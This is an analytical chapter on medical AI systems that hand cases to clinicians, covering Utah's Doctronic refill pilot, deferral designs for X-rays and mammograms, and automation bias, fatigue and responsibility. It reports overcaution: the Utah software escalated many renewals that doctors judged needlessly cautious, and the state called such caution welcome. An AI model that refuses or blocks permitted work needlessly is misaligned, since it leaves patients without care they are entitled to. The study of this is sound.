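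Under the agreement, doctors and the state will track the share of requests the software approves, how often doctors agree, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy in the first phase. The signed Doctronic terms set no required value for any of these measures, although the office says a clinical tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter review.

Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires a review of every decision for 1,000 patients. A 10% sample would leave about 900 of those patients without review.

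### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

| Software's action | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
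|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information |
| Escalated (280) | 193 | 87, which the doctor thought overly cautious |

The software may have missed a needed stop in the 65 cases, and it stopped needlessly in the 87. By these doctors' judgment, about 258 requests needed more than a routine renewal, and the software stopped on three quarters of them.

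A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved and in most cases saw no need for more information. At least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 in every 1,000 requests that neither would have approved. But the second doctors seem to have seen only the disagreements, so their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also give them a sample of the 655 agreed renewals, since they might have wanted more information about some of those.

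The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software did not ask about a recent kidney test, the reviewer would not have the result either, and both could approve an unsafe renewal. Agreement between the reviewers and the software is therefore better evidence of how well the software judges the information it has than of whether it asks the right questions.

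Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. If it contained 100 recommended renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would be consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors can disagree about harmless details while the software makes a rarer and more dangerous kind of mistake.

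In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as none, minor or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

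Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. But the state described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget. After any tuning, the company would have to test the system again on new cases.

### The medical board's objection

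On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions, and that patients who renew without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

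The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal before it went to the pharmacy, and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. It adds that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also criticises the letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, for bypassing the rules on public meetings.

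The reply is convincing for the first phase but not for the later ones. In the second phase, a patient may take the tablets before a doctor sees the case, and in the third phase doctors will never see most cases. The board's question about reassessment mainly concerns those two phases.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up part of that question in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A dispensing record lists the drugs a patient has collected but does not contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings or a doctor's note about a new pregnancy. The office accepted that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It defended the pilot by pointing out that busy clinics often approve refills without looking closely at recent results, and that Utah pharmacists can already supply some emergency refills from the dispensing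 record alone. It acknowledged, though, that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can usually talk to the patient in person.

The office considered requiring access to the patient's full record, or a free video visit, for renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic only encourage these steps and record why patients decline them. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also reasoned that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

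That last argument is weakened by the fact that the full record seems to matter a good deal for at least several drugs still on the list. The same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results for them. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit to a doctor at day 90. Patients taking the three drugs that prevent clots would answer questions about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations before each refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor.

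The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. These exclusions are fixed and do not change a threshold. The office and the board have set up a joint working group to examine pilots and new proposals.

### Liability, insurance and monthly reports

In the agreement, the state's licensing authority promised not to act against Doctronic for letting its software authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms. Anyone harmed can still seek every legal remedy. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and it must cover claims against the office and the licensing authority that arise from its work.

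Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes that doctor as an accountable practitioner. But in the signed terms, the licensing authority agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. In later phases, a doctor might therefore be named on a prescription without ever seeing the case, and face no professional discipline for it. A patient could still sue, but the name alone would not show that anyone had accepted the case.

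Doctronic announced a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, and Oskowitz told reporters that the company would "take the risk". But its terms of service, which the office reviewed in May, disclaimed liability for medical malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the cap would usually be $200. For renewals, the office proposed deleting the malpractice and relationship clauses and lifting the cap. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

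Insurance pays claims but does not settle who is legally at fault. Mello told a broadcaster, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, that courts had not worked out whether the company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Each month, Doctronic must tell the office how many requests its software accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. The report must also include complaints, trends that the company's doctors noticed, and a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases with personal details removed. The company has to report harm from a renewal only if it learns of it. The monthly reporting terms don't require it to contact patients a few months later, so someone who fainted after a renewal and went to an unconnected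 hospital might never appear in the figures. The office says it audits the key figures itself.

The pilot was still in its first phase in October 2026, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor had to approve every recommendation. The agreement was due to end that month unless the office extended it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the pilot, but did not mention an extension.

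Utah has allowed another company, Nolla Health, to go further and prescribe acne creams without an earlier prescription from a doctor. Doctors review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 patients afterwards in weekly reviews, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before the state gave its approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

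### Sending patients home after a skin check

Unlike software that renews prescriptions, software that checks skin lesions for cancer may have to hand over a case even when its confidence is high. It should refer a patient to a dermatologist if it assigns a 99% probability to melanoma, just as it should if it cannot classify the mole. It can discharge a patient without a specialist only when it finds with high confidence that the lesion is harmless. The share of patients it hands over therefore reflects both suspected cancers and uncertain cases.

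Results presented in October 2026 covered 8,391 patients in an autonomous skin-lesion pathway at two hospitals. The system would have discharged 37% of patients at one hospital and 32% at the other, but the actual rates were 31% and 25%, a difference of between 500 and 600 patients in total. A hospital that planned its staffing from the system's output would have overestimated discharges by roughly a fifth at the first hospital and over a quarter at the second.

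The most important question is how many of the discharged patients had cancer, which researchers can find out by matching the discharges with later cancer records. Follow-up has to be long enough for a missed melanoma to appear in those records, because a count made three months after discharge would leave out a melanoma that another doctor diagnoses in the following year.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

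Software that reports chest X-rays autonomously has the same one-sided design. It files a report only for X-rays it classifies as normal, and radiologists read all the others, including those with an obvious abnormality.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Chest specialists had established which images were abnormal. The tool cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. Radiologists would still have had to read about 91% of the images.

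$$\text{abnormal X-rays missed}=\frac{10}{1100}=0.9\%\qquad\text{selective risk}=\frac{10}{120+10}=7.7\%$$

In the earlier example of 10,000 mostly healthy patients, selective risk was very low even though the system missed a worrying share of disease. Here the tool missed under 1% of abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong because nearly three quarters of the patients had an abnormality. The original radiology reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, many presumably with minor findings, so the tool compares well with ordinary practice on this measure.

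A second Danish study by Plesner and colleagues (2024), *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, shows how the result depends on the threshold. The software estimated the probability that each of 1,961 X-rays contained an important finding, and the researchers tried three thresholds for that probability. The missed cases and the shares handed over can be calculated from the rates they published.

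| Share of abnormal X-rays caught | Abnormal X-rays missed, of 1,231 | Normal X-rays cleared, of 730 | Share handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 1 | 179 | 91% |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 | 82% |
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 | 79% |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one spares radiologists 165 normal X-rays but misses about 11 more abnormalities. The next step is much less attractive because it spares them only 41 more normal X-rays and misses about 12 more abnormalities. To apply the cost rule to these figures, a hospital would first need to know how serious the missed findings were.

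Both studies were retrospective, and specialists had read every image. A hospital that let the software file reports would lose those readings and depend on blind audits.

### Automating only confident mammogram readings

In breast screening, some designs, like CoDoC, let the software act alone on cases with low or high scores and send those in the middle range to a radiologist. Leibig and colleagues (2022) call this decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*.

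The researchers simulated this on German screening images. By itself, the software caught 84.6% of the cancers in the external test set, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. But when it answered only the 63% of cases in which it was most certain and referred the rest to the radiologist, the combination caught 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone and raised fewer false alarms.

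Screening had detected all the cancers in that test, so the result provides little evidence about cancers that neither radiologists nor software could see at the time.

Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, calculated uncertainty separately from the probability of cancer, because a very low or high probability can be misleading for an unfamiliar image. In their design, the software decides whether to recall a woman only when the uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram, as is standard in the Dutch screening service.

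In a simulation on 41,469 Dutch examinations, the software handled about 38%. Recall and cancer detection rates stayed close to those of two radiologists reading every examination. However, the two methods could find different cancers. The software could miss a fast-growing tumour and find a slow-growing one instead without changing the total. To judge the effect on patients, researchers need to compare the individual cancers and count those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

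### How the triggers compare

Of these systems, the Dutch mammography design comes closest to a pure confidence threshold because it measures uncertainty separately from risk. The German design infers confidence from a cancer score. The chest X-ray software in the 2024 study uses a risk score, so it also hands over cases it classifies as diseased with high confidence. Utah's published triggers are mostly fixed rules. The shares in the table therefore do not rank the systems by caution, and they also depend on how many patients were ill.

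| System | What triggers the handoff | Share handed over | Recipient | How missed halts come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | Conflicting data, possible complications, unpublished complexity limits | 28% | Doctronic physician | Review of every case in phase 1; later samples, pharmacists and complaints |
| Skin lesions | Patient not cleared for discharge | 69% and 75% not discharged | Dermatology service | Return visits and later cancer records |
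| Chest X-rays, 2023 | X-ray not classified as normal | 91% | Radiologist | Specialists' readings of every test image |
| Chest X-rays, 2024 | Risk score above a threshold | 79–91% | Radiologist | Specialists' readings of every test image |
| Mammograms, Germany | Cancer score between two thresholds | 37% | Radiologist | Comparison with cancers found at screening |
| Mammograms, Netherlands | Uncertainty above a threshold | About 62% | Two radiologists | Screening results and cancers diagnosed between rounds |

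## The person who takes over

A job title such as "radiologist" or "physician" is weak evidence that someone can take over a halted case. The recipient must be competent at the specific task, be available when the case arrives, and have the authority, time, and information needed to decide. A handoff can fail if any one of these is missing.

### When one condition is missing

Suppose the hospital's software halts on a chest X-ray on a Sunday. The radiologist on duty is a breast specialist who last read chest X-rays six years ago. Her licence lets her sign any report, and she accepts the case within a minute. She has plenty of time and the patient's full file, but she misses a faint line at the edge of the lung. She lacks only competence in reading chest X-rays, and a rota that lists licences would not show this.

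An operator at a chemical plant may know what to do but lack the authority to do it. He can see from the readings that a column has to be shut down, and he is at the controls with ten minutes to act. But the plant's rules reserve that decision for a supervisor, who is not answering the phone.

Availability and time are easy to confuse. A chest radiologist begins a 90-minute biopsy just before the software sends her an X-ray that can safely wait half an hour. Reading it would take her three minutes, but she is unavailable because she cannot leave the biopsy, and the hospital has not named a deputy. An alert driver watching the road is available, but if the car hands over control two seconds before a collision, he does not have time to prevent it.

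Missing information is the hardest problem for the recipient to notice. For example, a patient might tell the software that a mole has doubled in size since spring, but the software sends the dermatologist a sharp photograph without that information. Even with plenty of time to examine the photograph, the dermatologist could reasonably judge the mole harmless from the image alone.

When a recipient accepts a case, it shows little more than that someone was available. The hospital or plant has to check competence and authority when it draws up the rota, and it has to set the threshold so that the system hands over early enough to leave time for the work. If each of the five conditions held in 95% of handoffs and the failures were independent, all five would hold in only 77% of them (0.95⁵).

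### How a halt changes the decision

Even a well-qualified person taking over may decide differently after learning that the software has halted. Researchers who simulate these systems usually assume this doesn't happen, so they use decisions that clinicians made without AI for the halted cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. They have since revised the paper, and figures here are from the current version unless stated otherwise.

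The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can cause this condition alone or together, so the clinicians judged each disease separately and then chose among the standard treatments, which are antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

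Each clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's score for every disease. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of them.

The researchers did not use a confidence threshold to decide which scores to withhold. They used the known diagnoses to pick out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, about nine in ten of which were wrong. No real threshold would separate right from wrong so well. The design tests how people respond to a halt and leaves aside how well software chooses when to halt. The results for those 28 predictions were:

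| Result | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Right diagnostic decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the bad predictions almost restored diagnostic accuracy, but it recovered less than half of the loss in treatment accuracy. After a halt, clinicians wrongly diagnosed fewer diseases but missed more. They also left out 42% of needed treatments then, compared with 31% without AI.

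The 2025 version reported slightly higher treatment accuracy (64%, 53% and 58%) but the same pattern. In that version, the rise in missed treatments after a halt was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses and the fall in overall accuracy were not. Its abstract reports a 35% increase in missed treatments. This is a relative increase, about the same as the rise from 31% to 42%.

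Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent. They had all passed a question about what the message meant, so few can have misunderstood it, but people can understand a message and still be swayed by it. The visible scores may also have drawn attention away from the hidden one. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure can seem to explain everything. Finally, clinicians rated the cases as harder after a halt. The researchers suggest that this may have led them into slower, more analytical reasoning, which some research links to diagnostic errors. But the average rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, which seems too little to explain much.

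If the visible scores were the main cause, a system that withholds its whole answer might not have this effect. The study cannot show whether that is true, because the clinicians always saw some of the model's predictions.

Experience with AI may also matter. The 78 clinicians who had used AI in practice diagnosed equally accurately without AI and after a halt (64%), while the accuracy of the other 181 fell from 65% to 62%. Missed diagnoses rose in both groups, from 40% to 45% among experienced users and from 39% to 47% among the others. These differences are small, with wide margins of error. The experienced group was also older and included fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Wrong predictions reduced those practitioners' accuracy by 23 points, compared with six for physicians, so the apparent effect of experience may partly reflect training.

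A vignette study, which asks people to decide about written cases, cannot show what would happen to patients. A doctor on a ward can order another test, ask a colleague, or start antibiotics and reconsider the next day. She would probably also feel more pressure not to miss a treatment than someone completing a 20-minute survey for a gift card. Another weakness is that the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste may account for some of the later errors. This does not affect the comparison between the two groups that used AI.

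### What simulations leave out

The finding matters for any forecast that combines software with human reviewers. Suppose the software answers 60% of cases and gets 95% of those right. If clinicians handle the other 40% as well as they do without AI, the earlier formula for the reliability of the whole arrangement gives

$$0.60\times0.95+0.40\times0.62=81.8\%$$

If their accuracy after a halt is 55%, the result is 79.0%. A simulation that used the first figure would overstate reliability by nearly three points, which could be as large as the whole expected benefit. Its error on missed treatments would be larger. For every 100 treatments that patients in the halted cases needed, it would predict 31 missed, while the experiment suggests 42.

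The favourable results for CoDoC and for the German and Dutch mammography designs came from simulations of this kind, and the size of the error in them is unknown. Reading a mammogram for cancer differs from weighing three causes of respiratory failure, so the error could be smaller or even go in the opposite direction. A hospital that measures its radiologists' accuracy on cases where the software halts should therefore tell them that it has halted.

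### Whether to show the tentative answer

When the software stops on the X-ray from 14:02, it can send the radiologist the image alone or include its provisional reading of "no collapse" with the score of 0.81. Including the reading gives her a second opinion that may well be correct, but withholding it guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

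The 12-point fall in treatment accuracy when clinicians saw wrong predictions is strong evidence of automation bias. But Jabbour and colleagues selected those predictions because most were wrong, whereas an ordinary threshold also withholds many correct answers, as in Fastino's test of general questions. Good advice does help, since on the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% when they saw every prediction.

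These figures allow a rough estimate of when showing the answer is worthwhile. Let s be the share of tentative answers that are right, and suppose that a right answer adds five points to the clinician's accuracy and a wrong one takes away 12. Showing the answers then does more good than harm, compared with having no AI, when

$$5s>12(1-s)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s>0.71$$

The estimate is crude because the two effects come from different predictions, and neither set was entirely right or wrong. It still suggests that treating all halted cases the same way may be a mistake. If the scores are well calibrated, a reading scored 0.81 may be worth showing, while one scored 0.55 probably is not.

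Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, argue that a system that stops should give the person taking over more than notice that it has stopped. In their method, guided deferral, a language model reads the written report of a spinal scan and judges whether the report describes a given type of narrowing at a given level of the spine. If the model is too uncertain, it passes the question to a person, along with its estimated probability, its main reason for the finding and its main reason against it.

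The study tested this on the 30 most uncertain of 540 questions, with 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists. Participants answered each question first and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer. All 20 were more accurate with guidance than in their first answers, and on average they were also more accurate than the model. Whether they changed an answer depended on whether the model was right, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to it.

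The participants committed to an answer before they saw the model's, so the study does not show that a recipient should see the tentative answer from the start. It also had no group that took a second look without guidance. Every question had only two possible answers, so a disagreement meant that either the person or the model was wrong, and knowing this could by itself have prompted a more careful reading. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, no guidance appeared and the mistake went uncorrected. Specialists would probably benefit less because they would make fewer mistakes.

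*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, September 2026) presents a version of learning to defer, in which software decides who handles each case. It adds a third option to the usual choice between the AI and a person, which is to send the case to a person together with the AI's answer. The main test used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The researchers tested the rule on 14 possible findings in each image and repeated the test on two larger datasets.

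| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Best rule with two options | Best rule with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the best rule sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. Giving the radiologist AI help on every finding was barely better than giving none, so the advantage came from being selective.

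A rule based only on which of the 14 findings was in question, with no information from the image, also reached 97.5%, so the selection did not require judging individual patients. The rule must have learned which findings radiologists judge better with AI help and which they judge better alone, and applied that to every patient. A hospital could write such a rule as a short list of findings, provided it had measured its own radiologists on each one.

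Several features of the test probably make the method look better than it is. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers combined their readings into one imaginary radiologist, who may be more accurate than any real one. On the two larger datasets, they simulated both the AI and the AI-assisted radiologist. The radiologists also read the images before this system existed, so the results cannot include any effect of being told that software has handed over a case. The 97.5% accuracy is per finding, so if errors were independent, all 14 findings would be right for only about 70% of patients.

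The two sides of the dispute are easier to reconcile if the recipient answers first. A radiologist could record her own reading, and the software could then show its provisional reading if the two differ. That would protect her first judgment from automation bias while still letting her catch an oversight. This approach takes longer, and the only direct support for it here is the small test by Strong and colleagues. It suits diagnosis much better than machine control, where the operator needs the controller's latest settings at once.

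### Fatigue during a shift

The person who takes over may be less competent by noon than at nine in the morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, which means about 11 more false alarms per 100 healthy women.

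Most methods for learning to defer assume that the person's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues let it vary with time, t. Their ideal rule hands over a case when

$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side is the probability that m_t, the person's answer at that moment, is the correct answer, y. The right side is the probability of the software's best answer. A neural network uses the person's recent cases to estimate whether they are doing well or badly.

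The method did better than ordinary learning to defer in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hateful posts, but all the experts were simulated. For the photographs, their accuracy followed curves taken from real annotators. The researchers had found nine annotators in that dataset whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. For the X-rays, the researchers modelled a radiologist's changing accuracy over a working week, and for the posts they used invented patterns.

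The method also requires feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right. Someone can check the label on a photograph immediately, but a tumour that a radiologist missed may go unnoticed for months. The simulations included delayed, incorrect and missing feedback, and a hospital would have to cope with all three at once.

FALCON, a method from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, avoids the need for feedback by assuming how people tire. It counts the cases a person has received, ρ, and predicts accuracy from a curve with a short warm-up followed by a decline. After the peak, the curve is

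$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Here w_peak and w_base are the highest and lowest levels of accuracy, k sets how steeply accuracy falls, and ρ_mid is the number of cases after which it has fallen halfway. In one example, if a session has 100 cases, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases, then falls to 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60. The software learns to hand over the cases where the person's help is most valuable, up to a limit.

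FALCON was more accurate than the existing methods at every level of coverage on four image datasets, two of them from medical research. But the simulated people tired along the same kind of curve that the software had trained on, so the result shows only that the method works if people tire roughly as assumed. In the simulation, only the cases the software hands over cause fatigue, and each causes the same amount. But a radiologist's other work tires her too, and one difficult scan can tire her more than ten easy ones.

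A good estimate of fatigue also raises the question of how to use it. Under the earlier cost rule, an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 20. Suppose an image scores 0.90 and the radiologist's error rate rises from 3% when she is fresh to 10% when she is tired.

| Who decides | Chance of an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh radiologist | 3% | 50 |
| Software | 10% | 100 |
| Tired radiologist | 10% | 120 |

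Late in the shift, letting the software release its reading is the cheapest option with the staff on duty, but the patient's risk of a wrong report is still more than three times what it was in the morning. Calling in a rested colleague would bring the cost back down to 50. A fatigue-aware threshold therefore helps during an unexpectedly long shift, but a hospital that relies on it every evening is understaffed.

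### Working only on halted cases

A person who takes over halted cases can appear less accurate even if her skill has not changed. Suppose a radiologist misreads 1.5% of the easiest 90% of X-rays and 16.5% of the hardest 10%, or 3% overall. If the software takes over the easier ones, her error rate rises to 16.5%. Using that rate in the cost rule would lower the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.82. The work is also more tiring, because 50 halted cases may contain as many difficult images as 500 ordinary ones.

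Deferral also changes the mix of diagnoses the recipient sees. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using a dataset in which only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over about 10% of all images, they handed over 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. In a batch of 1,000 images with the same share of collapsed lungs, the recipient would find 12 to 16 of them among the roughly 100 images handed over, compared with the three she would expect in 100 images chosen at random.

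To test whether such a skewed mix affects people, the researchers recruited 226 participants. Of the three 2026 studies of changing human performance, only this one tested real recipients. Each participant classified 150 images of galaxies, handed over by a deferral method, as smooth or not smooth. Some saw an even mix, while others saw mostly one type. Those with a heavily skewed set were less accurate on the more common type, whichever type that was.

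The participants seemed to doubt an answer after giving it many times in a row, like students who have marked "C" five times and begin to doubt the sixth. Pesenti and colleagues favour this explanation, although it comes from exploratory analysis. Research on visual search would have predicted a different error, the prevalence effect, in which airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss targets that appear rarely. If the explanation applies to radiologists, one who sees a long run of collapsed lungs might start to doubt the next one. However, the study used galaxies rather than X-rays, and a radiologist who knows why the software halts may expect an unusual mix of cases.

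An earlier experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), which Pesenti and colleagues cite, is more encouraging. People felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases an AI had handed over than when they worked on randomly chosen ones. Feeling capable may help keep people in the job, though they can feel capable without being accurate.

A hospital can reduce the skew by mixing the answered cases due for audit into the worklist without marking them.

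### False warnings and lost practice

Needless halts use up the recipient's attention as well as her time. Imagine a program that monitors software for detecting brain haemorrhages and warns a radiologist when it suspects an error. It catches 75% of the software's errors and also raises a false warning on 10% of the correct results. The value of a warning depends heavily on how often the software is wrong:

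| Errors in 1,000 scans | Justified warnings | False warnings | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 96 | 24% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 99 | 7% |

Improving the detection software makes the same monitor more annoying, because the software makes fewer errors while the false warnings continue. At four minutes each, 99 false warnings take more than six and a half hours. If the radiologist starts dismissing warnings quickly and overlooks a third of the justified ones, the monitor's effective catch rate falls from 75% to 50%. The hospital should therefore measure how many errors the radiologist corrects after a warning, as well as how many the monitor flags.

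People can also lose skill during time away from a task, and the fatigue models do not cover this. FALCON restores a person's accuracy at the start of each session, so it cannot represent a skill that fades over a year.

The loss of practice depends on which cases the software handles. If it reports only normal X-rays, a radiologist still sees nearly all the disease, but she sees fewer healthy lungs and may become less sure of how much they normally vary. At a plant where software runs the column, the operators may lose almost all their practice. If the controller halts ten times a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew takes over about twice a year, and an individual operator may go a full year without setting the valves by hand. A monthly drill would give each crew 12 practice takeovers a year, and the plant could vary who takes the controls.

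## Who is responsible after a handoff

When the radiologist accepts the X-ray from 14:02 and signs the report, the hospital's rules make her responsible for the reading. "Responsible" can mean at least four things here. It can mean having the task of reading the image, the authority to decide what the report says, or a duty to explain a decision to a patient, a manager or a court. It can also mean legal liability, which is having to pay compensation or face a penalty when someone comes to harm.

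When the radiologist accepts the case, she takes on the task and the authority together. The duty to explain and the liability mostly stay with whoever held them before, although she gains some of each.

| Meaning | Before the halt | After she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Software | Radiologist |
| Authority to decide | Software, with the hospital's permission | Radiologist |
| Duty to explain | Hospital and developer | Hospital and developer for the score, the threshold and the wait; radiologist for her reading |
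| Legal liability | Hospital and developer, as the law provides | The same, plus any liability for the radiologist's own mistakes |

The radiologist cannot explain the score of 0.81 or the threshold of 0.95, and her acceptance does not release the people who can.

### The argument for transfer

The case for holding the recipient responsible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system stopped in time for a person to change the outcome.
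2. The recipient was qualified, informed and free to decide.
3. The recipient accepted the case.
4. Therefore, the recipient answers for what follows.

The argument relies on the widely accepted principle that someone who knowingly takes control, and is able to use it well, should answer for how she uses it. This works in ordinary cases, where the radiologist has time to read the image and can ask for another scan or refuse the case.

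"What follows" covers only results that depended on her decision, so she is not responsible for a collapse that worsened before 14:09. Others can be responsible too. If the software attaches the wrong patient's name to an image and she signs without checking it, she is at fault for not checking and the hospital is at fault for the mix-up.

### Where the premises fail

Suppose the controller on the distillation column keeps a high confidence score, and so does not hand over, until the liquid level reaches 79%. The automatic shutdown is at 80% and the level is rising by two points a minute, so the operator has 30 seconds. A manual correction takes at least 12 minutes to work, so he cannot prevent the shutdown however skilled he is, and pressing "accept" does not change that. The people who designed the controller to hand over so late are responsible for the shutdown. The operator would still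 be responsible for making things worse, for example by overriding the safety system to keep the unit running.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, reach a similar conclusion about medical machines that touch or move patients. They argue that human control belongs at the points where intervention can affect the outcome. They propose that a machine be allowed to act only if it performs well and people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for its effects, and keep the harm within limits. If a robot that repositions patients fails these tests, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse to use it. Naming a nurse as its supervisor would not help if the robot can drop a patient faster than she can react. The proposal is conceptual, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that it needs testing.

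An alert does not transfer a task until someone accepts it. If the X-ray from 14:02 is still on the worklist at 15:30, the task belongs to no one, and the hospital is responsible for the delay because it promised the patient a reading and arranged the staffing. But acceptance cannot be the only source of an individual's responsibility, or people could avoid blame by ignoring alerts. The rota gives the radiologist on duty a responsibility to respond, so she is at fault if she sees the alert and continues her coffee break, but not if she is in the middle of a biopsy and the hospital has named no deputy.

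Suppose the software stops on sixty images in an hour and the radiologist accepts them all. Each image takes three minutes to read properly, but she has only one. She is well qualified and can see every image, but she doesn't have enough time to exercise her judgment. If the rush raises her error rate from 3% to 10%, she will misread about six images instead of two, and nobody can tell afterwards which errors the rush caused. The hospital is responsible for the overload. The radiologist has a smaller duty to accept only the images she has time to read and report that the rest are waiting, because accepting all sixty without complaint hides the shortage from the people who could fix it.

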